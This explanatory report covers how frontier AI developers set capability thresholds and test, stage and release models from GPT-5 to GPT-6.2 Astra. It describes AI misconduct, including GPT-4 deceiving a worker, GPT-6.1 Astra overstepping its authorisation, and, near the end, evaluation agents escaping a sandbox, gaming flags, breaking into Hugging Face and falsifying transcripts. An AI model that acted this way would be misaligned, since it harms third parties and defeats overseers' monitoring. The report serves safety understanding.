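# Testing and releasing frontier language models responsibly: GPT-5 and its successors

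## The question raised by GPT-5 and what followed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that build such models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, add protections, and then decide who may use them. OpenAI released GPT-5, a generation of its language models, on 7 August 2025. As early as 2023, before OpenAI had begun to train GPT-5, people were arguing over whether anyone could build it responsibly and which tests should come before its release.

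### The debate of 2023

The argument started with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released on 14 March 2023. In between, OpenAI had more than fifty outside specialists probe the model for harmful behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. It also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became the independent testing organisation METR. The Center's staff tested whether GPT-4 could acquire money and computing power and copy itself to new servers. In these preliminary tests it could not, though the staff worked with earlier versions than the one OpenAI released and could not train the model further for the task. In one widely reported episode, GPT-4 got a hired online worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment.

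This set a weak precedent because no law required the tests, OpenAI picked the testers, and nobody had published in advance what result would stop the release.

Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that tens of thousands of people eventually signed. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to develop shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. GPT-5 was the obvious candidate for the pause, and an early version of the letter asserted that OpenAI was already training it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied this at an MIT event that April, saying the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He added that it was building other things on top of GPT-4 that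 also raised safety questions.

Commercial rivalry was already a factor in 2022. TIME reported that Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot Claude that summer but kept testing it internally instead of releasing it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway.

No major laboratory adopted the pause, and GPT-5 has been released and is now almost out of use. Anyone who asks the 2023 question today can check their answer against what happened.

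### From GPT-5 to December 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system that combines a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the reasoning model as potentially dangerous in biology. Updates followed every few months. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the company's approach to safety as largely unchanged.

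OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and its first to reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and develop new attacks on them, even in well-defended targets and without human direction.

OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. OpenAI rated the new model Critical for cybersecurity and High, one level down, for biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public release rated High for speeding up AI research, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic and Google released new flagships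 within the same ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

As of early December 2026, OpenAI has only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a short pause. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from the interface that other companies' software uses to call its models on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

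One measure of how far capability moved over those months is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original chart. At that rate, GPT-5's figure would grow nine or ten times in thirteen months, to something like 22 hours by the time of GPT-6 Astra. This is a projection of the trend, not a measurement of Astra. METR's staff now find such measurements harder to make, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

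The gains are also uneven. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can pose a serious hacking risk while doing mediocre work on other tasks, so its overall usefulness is a poor guide to which dangers need testing.

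### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer has the network predict each next fragment of an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. For GPT-5, the training data included material from the public internet, partner companies, users, and paid trainers, with filters to remove personal information and some harmful content. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text but is not yet an assistant.

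The main method of post-training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI used RL to teach the GPT-5 reasoning models to write out a chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before it answers or acts. To make GPT-5 flatter users less, the company also scored its replies in realistic conversations for flattery and used the scores as a reward signal. To make it more honest about failure, OpenAI gave it tasks with a missing file or a broken search tool and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish.

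Rewards can also teach a model the wrong behavior. If a grader misses a confident bluff and rewards it, training reinforces bluffing. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that models may learn to cheat or trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not.

An engineer who writes ordinary software can, at least in principle, read the code to learn what the program will do. Developers grow neural networks instead of designing them, as TIME put it, and someone who looks inside one finds mostly numbers that nobody can read. A frontier model develops dangerous abilities along with useful ones, without anyone specifying them, so developers need to test the model to find out what the dangerous ones are.

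### The two documents

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its safety tests, their results and the safeguards in place. Readers need to check which version of the model the tests covered. OpenAI did not rerun its GPT-5 safety evaluations for the most powerful setting, gpt-5-thinking-pro, which runs gpt-5-thinking with extra computing power. It judged the gpt-5-thinking results to be strong proxies. That judgement may well have been right, but it was not a test result.

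The emphasis of system cards has also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about fifty pages on whether the model follows its instructions and whether humans can still monitor its reasoning before the section on dangerous capabilities begins on page 71.

A safety framework, which comes earlier, is a developer's written policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if they appear. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023, half a year after the open letter, and twelve had done so by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Eight include conditions under which the company would stop developing a model, rather than only withhold it from sale. California now requires large developers to write,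 publish and comply with such a framework. The system card is the company's own account of how it kept the commitments in its framework, so the two are best read together.

### Forms of release

Developers usually give a new model to their own staff before releasing it to customers. This internal deployment already carries risk, since a model that writes and runs code on company systems can do damage there. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

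Staged release means giving access to a few users and widening it as evidence accumulates. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI access programme called Daybreak, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A gap of days leaves little time to learn from the early users, so whether a release is meaningfully staged depends partly on the time between stages.

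General release opens a model to anyone who signs up. According to OpenAI's list of releases, GPT-6 began rolling out to ChatGPT users worldwide on 7 October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document of the same date, covers those two models but not Astra, another member of the GPT-6 family, so one brand name can apply to models with quite different risks.

Developers restrict access to some models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 uses the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic limits Mythos mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Cyber for approved security customers.

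Publishing the weights is a much bigger step than any of these. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines, and train the refusals out of it. The Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a new model in the same week that PYMNTS reported the limits on GPT-6 Cyber. If tests miss a problem in a hosted model, the developer can stop further harm by withdrawing it. OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after it proved too eager to please, and it can switch GPT-5 off whenever it chooses. Nobody can recall published weights, so only tests done before publication can change the outcome.

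### Three kinds of harm

Testers look for harm from misuse, harm from the model's own actions, and everyday harm to users. Each kind of harm needs a different measurement.

Misuse is harm that a person does with the model's help, such as attacking a hospital's computers or producing a pathogen. Because a determined attacker will look for the most the model can do, testers try to bring out its full ability through tools, prompting, extra training or computing time. This is called elicitation, and too little of it makes a model seem safer than it is. OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert-led assessments to rate Astra's hacking ability.

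A model can also do harm that no user wants, which is usually called misalignment. An agent with a legitimate task might bypass a security control that is in its way, or report unfinished work as finished. Testers therefore need to know both the most a model can do and what it tends to do when a rule stands between it and a good score. Its tendencies are hard to establish because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The tests in the Astra card include whether the model respects warnings and whether it leaves alone a honeypot, an opening that the testers planted on purpose. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over this kind of conduct, in particular how well it stayed within its authorisation.

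Strong hacking ability makes a model more dangerous both when a malicious user directs it and when the model itself is misaligned. OpenAI therefore strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by Astra from either cause.

Everyday harms, such as false medical claims, flattery that feeds a bad decision, emotional dependence on a chatbot, and unsuitable answers to children, are individually smaller but far more common. Testers need to know how often they occur in ordinary use, so they work with conversations that resemble real traffic. In OpenAI's early comparisons on live traffic, flattery was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users with GPT-5's fast model than with GPT-4o. Collecting live traffic requires some of the public to be using the model already, so some of the evidence on everyday harm arrives only after release has begun. Rare harms are even harder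 to measure, as OpenAI acknowledged about emotional dependence, which it considered important but apparently infrequent.

A developer can infer little about other kinds of harm from a good test result on one. For example, a model that refuses every request for help making a nerve agent can still delete a customer's files.

### From threshold to release decision

The work has a natural order, though the steps overlap and developers return to an earlier step after a bad result. For example, OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking ability could reach the Critical level.

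1. Set the capability thresholds, and write down what happens if a model reaches them. This belongs before training, while nobody yet has a finished product to defend.
2. Schedule the tests, starting during training and before internal deployment, and secure the environment in which they run.
3. Measure dangerous capabilities with serious elicitation and compare the results with the thresholds. Part of this step is working out how much a given score proves.
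4. Test the model's conduct: whether it is honest, and whether it stays within its instructions when it has a reason not to.
5. Build safeguards that match the findings and have people attack them. Everyday harms need their own tests at this stage.
6. Give external evaluators enough access and time to find what the developer missed, and meet whatever the law requires.
7. Decide whether to release the model widely, release it in stages, restrict it or hold it back, and publish the evidence in the system card. Monitoring continues for as long as anyone can use the model.

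## Deciding in advance which capabilities call for extra caution

The wording of a capability threshold matters because a threshold about helping novices calls for different tests and protections from one about helping experts. If the wording is vague, the company has to decide what it meant after seeing the test results.

### Building a threshold

Developers first have to decide how severe a harm must be to call for extra caution. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI deliberately set this high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The legal threshold is lower, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European legal requirements, includes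 any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would therefore count under the Frontier Governance Framework but not under the Preparedness Framework.

The next step is to trace how a model could contribute to the harm. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons follow five stages: ideation (forming a plan), acquisition (getting the materials), magnification (growing the agent in quantity), formulation (turning it into a usable form) and release (spreading it). Whoever sets the threshold then looks for the point where people now get stuck and a model could help them continue. For entirely new weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) identifies that point as scarce expertise. A group with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities would still need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists,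 so a model that could replace the specialist would remove the main barrier.

The last step is to define the ability by stating who gets the help, what it enables them to do, and what it is compared with. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) enough help, beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat.

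Fixing the comparison year prevents danger from building up unnoticed. If a developer instead compared each new model with the best chatbot already on sale, every model would seem to add only a little, and the industry could reach a very dangerous level in small steps without anyone crossing a threshold. Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline, comparing the help a model gives with new weapons to the help the best AI models of 2023 could give.

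OpenAI also limits which risks get a threshold. Each risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that this restricts the framework to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. The objection is a good one, since a risk can be serious even if nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI does keep a list of "research categories" for risks that fail one of the tests, but the list can't include risks nobody has thought of.

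### The current thresholds

OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025. It used that version's definitions to rate GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, though by then it had announced a rewrite of the framework. Anthropic's definitions here come from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree on biology and chemistry. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. Its higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that can replace scarce specialists in work on weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that, connected to laboratory equipment, can complete the full engineering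 or synthesis of a biological threat with no human involved. CB-2 has no such automation clause, so a model that could run a laboratory on its own but only reproduce known agents would be Critical for OpenAI and might not reach CB-2.

The companies differ more on hacking. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. Astra met this definition, in part by breaking out of a hardened browser. Anthropic's thresholds cover known weapons, new weapons, misaligned AI in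 high-stakes settings and automated research, but not hacking as such. Anthropic therefore restricted Mythos on some basis other than a cyber threshold like OpenAI's.

OpenAI's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research include numbers. A model reaches the High level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their situation in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would consider this level reached if there were a superhuman research agent, or if a new model generation arrived in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024 and that pace lasted several months.

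Anthropic would consider its threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider it met if it saw or expected AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. In Anthropic's worked example, larger computers and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power by 9 in an ordinary year. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so the multiplier becomes 9 × 9 = 81. By the same reasoning, a fivefold rate, which is OpenAI's Critical level, would give 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000. The companies use different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic's threshold should be met much earlier than OpenAI's Critical one.

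In an amendment to its stock-market prospectus filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, contains Anthropic's judgement that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's definition covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has seen.

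The definitions are weakest for loss of control. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and concealment. Such systems cross it once they could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Because the threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do, a company could cross it just by giving an existing model more access. OpenAI's legal document has three tiers. At the middle tier, a model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. At the top tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for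 self-improvement.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the levels for hacking and for biological and other mass-casualty weapons if its help would cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. AI research has two levels, one for substantially accelerating research and another for fully automating a research team's work at comparable cost. The framework also describes exploratory levels for models whose reasoning and stealth could undermine human control. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, before releasing the model to the public. For the AI research levels, it also conducts this review for large-scale internal use.

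### What happens when a model crosses one

OpenAI and Anthropic attach quite different consequences to their thresholds.

| Threshold | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Meet its High security standard; put strong safeguards against misuse in place before external release |
| OpenAI High, cyber | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
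| OpenAI High, AI self-improvement | Meet its High security standard |
| OpenAI Critical, all three areas | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Keep or improve its "ASL-3" package: classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on exemptions, red-teaming and security against theft |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Apply protections at least that strong to a wider set of uses; advise policymakers on the likeliest routes to an attack |
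| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices and the overall risk |
| Anthropic, automated research | Pursue ambitious security research; log and analyse all critical development work; assess alignment systematically; strengthen its own red-teaming; publish a risk report with outside review |

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the April 2025 version, identified two weaknesses that are visible in the table. Only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, so OpenAI could rate a model High at AI research without having to add any. OpenAI also had not yet worked out what it would do about Critical models other than stop.

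The second weakness became a practical problem in August 2026. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Instead, it announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and eleven days later said it was rewriting the framework. It also paused only part of Astra's development. It stopped the work that fell short of stricter security controls and, as it later explained, continued smaller-scale work under them. The point of writing down a response in advance is to let people predict it. OpenAI's response may have been sensible, but nobody outside the company could have predicted it from the framework.

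### Categories that came and went

In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies are societal, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. It planned to rely instead on its usage rules and investigations of influence operations. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list because fissile material is hard to get and much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so proper study is impossible outside government.

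OpenAI also split up an older category, model autonomy. It made self-improvement a tracked category because an acceleration in AI progress that was hard to follow seemed a distinct and possibly irreversible danger. It moved the abilities to act alone over long periods and to survive and spread without permission to the research list because it considered the threat models too immature. The company also dropped its "low" and "medium" ratings, saying they had played no practical part in its work. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts disagreed about the changes, and that several praised OpenAI for publishing the new version voluntarily.

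Legal requirements have since brought persuasion back. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation among the four risks in its legal framework, but gives it no tiers and says that monitoring after release will probably do more good than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind took the opposite view in September 2025 and added a capability level for manipulation. The companies seem to disagree mainly about whether anyone can usefully measure manipulation before a model is released, and much less about whether it is harmful.

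Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its original 2023 policy tied each capability level to a fixed set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, partly because of what rivals might do. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, instead of using fixed safety levels.

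### Acting on proof or acting on doubt

Even when a company defines a threshold well, test results will often leave it unsure whether a model has crossed it. Part of the reason, according to OpenAI, is that some tests can only help to rule a capability out. A model that fails the easy parts of a task will surely fail the whole task, but a model that passes has only shown that it can do those parts, and it might still be unable to help a real person build a weapon. The range between clear failure and proven danger is wide, and a developer needs a rule for models that fall within it.

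OpenAI has taken extra precautions whenever tests cannot rule out a danger, rather than waiting for tests to show it. GPT-5 is the standard example. Under OpenAI's framework, the reasoning model would be High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of this, but it treated the model as High anyway and switched on the corresponding safeguards. It had already done the same for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that could carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

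Adding safeguards can be reasonable even without definitive evidence that a model has a dangerous ability. Let p be the probability that it does, M the loss from missing it, and F the loss from adding unnecessary safeguards. The expected loss is p × M without safeguards and (1 − p) × F with them, so safeguards are the better choice whenever p is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards at any probability above 1%. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises to about 2%. Lack of definitive evidence is therefore a weak reason to do nothing about a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

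A false alarm about GPT-5 would also have caused fairly little extra work. In June 2025, two months before the release, OpenAI had announced how it was strengthening its biology safeguards as its models approached the High level. Developers can reuse most safeguards from one model to the next, so much of the work was already done by August.

Extra caution disrupts more legitimate work when the dangerous skill is also an everyday one. Many more customers need help with software security than with pathogens. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, and could also interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. OpenAI's new monitoring also uses about 20% more computing power, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had applied it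 to all of Astra's work with tools since 7 August, the day it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level.

The same article describes what can happen when a developer underestimates a model. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards it was already using on released products would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them to this model. The "cannot rule out" rule is meant to prevent this error, and it only works if developers apply it to every capable model, including unreleased ones.

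Astra is a better example of the rule's value. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based its warning on preliminary evaluations from the previous few days, and the company tightened security at once. Twenty-five days later, it had enough evidence to rate the model Critical. If it had waited for that evidence, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under controls meant for a weaker one.

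Nobody can rule out a capability with complete certainty, so a company applying the rule must decide how much doubt is enough to call for extra caution. OpenAI has not published a figure, so two careful teams could reach different ratings from the same GPT-5 results without breaking the rule.

### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, graded twelve companies' frameworks in 2025. Its reviewers used 65 criteria drawn from established practice in safety-critical industries, grouped by how well a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company adopting the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 52%.

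Most commonly, companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, specify the capability at which they would pause development, or search systematically for risks nobody had yet thought of. These grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. They are also based on documents, so a company could score well and then ignore its own policy.

OpenAI defines severe harm with figures but promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of it, which could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. The thresholds themselves also depend heavily on vague words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "reasonably hardened". OpenAI sets score levels in advance on its automated tests to signal that a model may have reached a threshold, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment" over all the evidence. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to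 do, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

Anthropic, whose reply is the most direct of any developer's, writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. A precise number attached to a poor test would only give false confidence. Anthropic's alternative is to ask for strong arguments, but it admits that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good one. It would therefore prefer outside bodies, ideally backed by governments, to judge whether each argument is adequate.

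The reply is convincing about tests, since Anthropic's threshold for AI research is among the most numerical in any framework and the company still had to rely on a judgement about future models to decide that it had met the threshold. It is less convincing about risk tolerance. How large a chance of catastrophe a company may impose on everyone else is a question of values, and a company could set a number today, even if it can't yet measure how close its models come to it.

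At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that all developers share a set of capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers average the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, reverse the sign and apply the exponential function. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor its models.

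Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text and counts tokens the same way. But it measures general ability, so a model's score would not show whether the model could help a novice culture a pathogen or break into a hardened browser. Developers could use perplexity to decide when to pause and examine a model, but they would still need threat models and specific thresholds to know what to look for.

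## When to test and how to keep the tests themselves safe

A developer can check a model before and during a training run, before its own staff use the model, before release, and after each significant update. METR compared safety policies and found that they typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after it. The policies cover internal use less consistently. OpenAI's framework for legal requirements applies to models the company has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

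### What each check can catch

Before training there is no new model to test, so the first check is a forecast. The developer uses earlier models and the planned computing power to estimate what the new model will be able to do, then asks whether its security and safeguards would be adequate. This is the only check before the weights exist, which matters because training a model is harder to undo than giving people access to it. Withdrawing a model from customers or staff stops misuse through those channels, but the weights are still on the company's servers, where someone might steal them.

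Testing during training can catch bad behaviour while rewards are reinforcing it. In 2026 OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from one of its training runs and found that agents (models working on tasks with tools) probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on. In some cases the grader had rewarded them for it. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. A test of the finished model might reveal the same behaviour, but the developer would then have to train it out.

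Before internal deployment, tests alone may not show whether a model is safe to give real work on company systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, which revealed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows each task from start to finish, and then restored limited access. An internal trial is therefore also a test, provided that few people take part and someone monitors the model.

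The check before release is the first that can cover the whole product, including the standing instructions, filters and monitoring that customers get with the model. In one set of OpenAI's hacking tests, the model's tendency to compromise surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. Results for the bare model may therefore overstate the danger to the public, but good results for the product are no reason to trust the bare model that researchers run in-house.

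Old test results may no longer hold after a developer updates a model, or gives an unchanged model new tools or wider access. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty about its own actions and on staying within its authorisation, according to reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A developer that relied on the older model's results would have missed both problems.

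### The argument that release is too late

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that companies and outside testers, including METR itself, had focused too much on testing models before release. Pre-release testing suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public before the company releases it.

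METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its release. A thief could steal the weights and use the model without any of the developer's protections. Employees could misuse it for their own ends, and METR doubted that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret how to use such systems. The model itself could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights out of the company, possibly during training. A test shortly before release comes too late for all of these. METR compared developing such models to research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories must have strong security long before anyone has a product.

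METR recommended that companies forecast a model's capabilities before training it, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, secure the weights, and monitor internal use. It also recommended that they tell the public how they make these decisions and strengthen protection for whistleblowers. METR still wanted companies to test models before release, which it considered probably necessary but insufficient.

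In 2025 the argument's weak point was a lack of cases, especially for the third route, but one occurred eighteen months later. Afterward, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, wrote that external deployment was no longer the important barrier for harm, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. But the case also complicates METR's advice that companies run dangerous-capability evaluations earlier, because the harm happened during one of these evaluations, and a model tested earlier may not have finished its safety training.

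### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well two models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not intend to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work because it wanted to know the most the models could do.

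Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, with no direct internet connection. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal server. The agents found that they could leave messages for one another on this server. They also found previously unknown flaws in it that gave them a way to reach the internet.

OpenAI both missed warnings and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents in training runs had begun leaving messages on the server by 12 May, and around 26 May an internal team saw them exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be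 stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the server, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Responders took the server offline, revoked the credentials and rebuilt it with some of the security holes closed. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how significant the message board was when cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

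Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a few accounts and applications belonging to customers of other services. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI shut down the evaluation after an alert on 19 July, when agents were taking over parts of its own infrastructure. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the attack.

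### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Most of the activity came from the research prototype. A shorter summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%.

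Within four hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify cheats. So hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check.

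Some agents also tried to falsify the transcripts that testers normally rely on to find out what happened. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The trials were small, and the investigators did not see any agent succeed in editing the master copies.

OpenAI blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages from other agents that distracted them from their work. The evidence that impossible tasks contributed is strong. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work.

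The company's description of the incident as an outlier is harder to accept, because the elements involved were common even if the particular combination may have been rare. Agents had been attempting break-outs in training since May, and OpenAI's own review showed such behaviour increasing during a training run.

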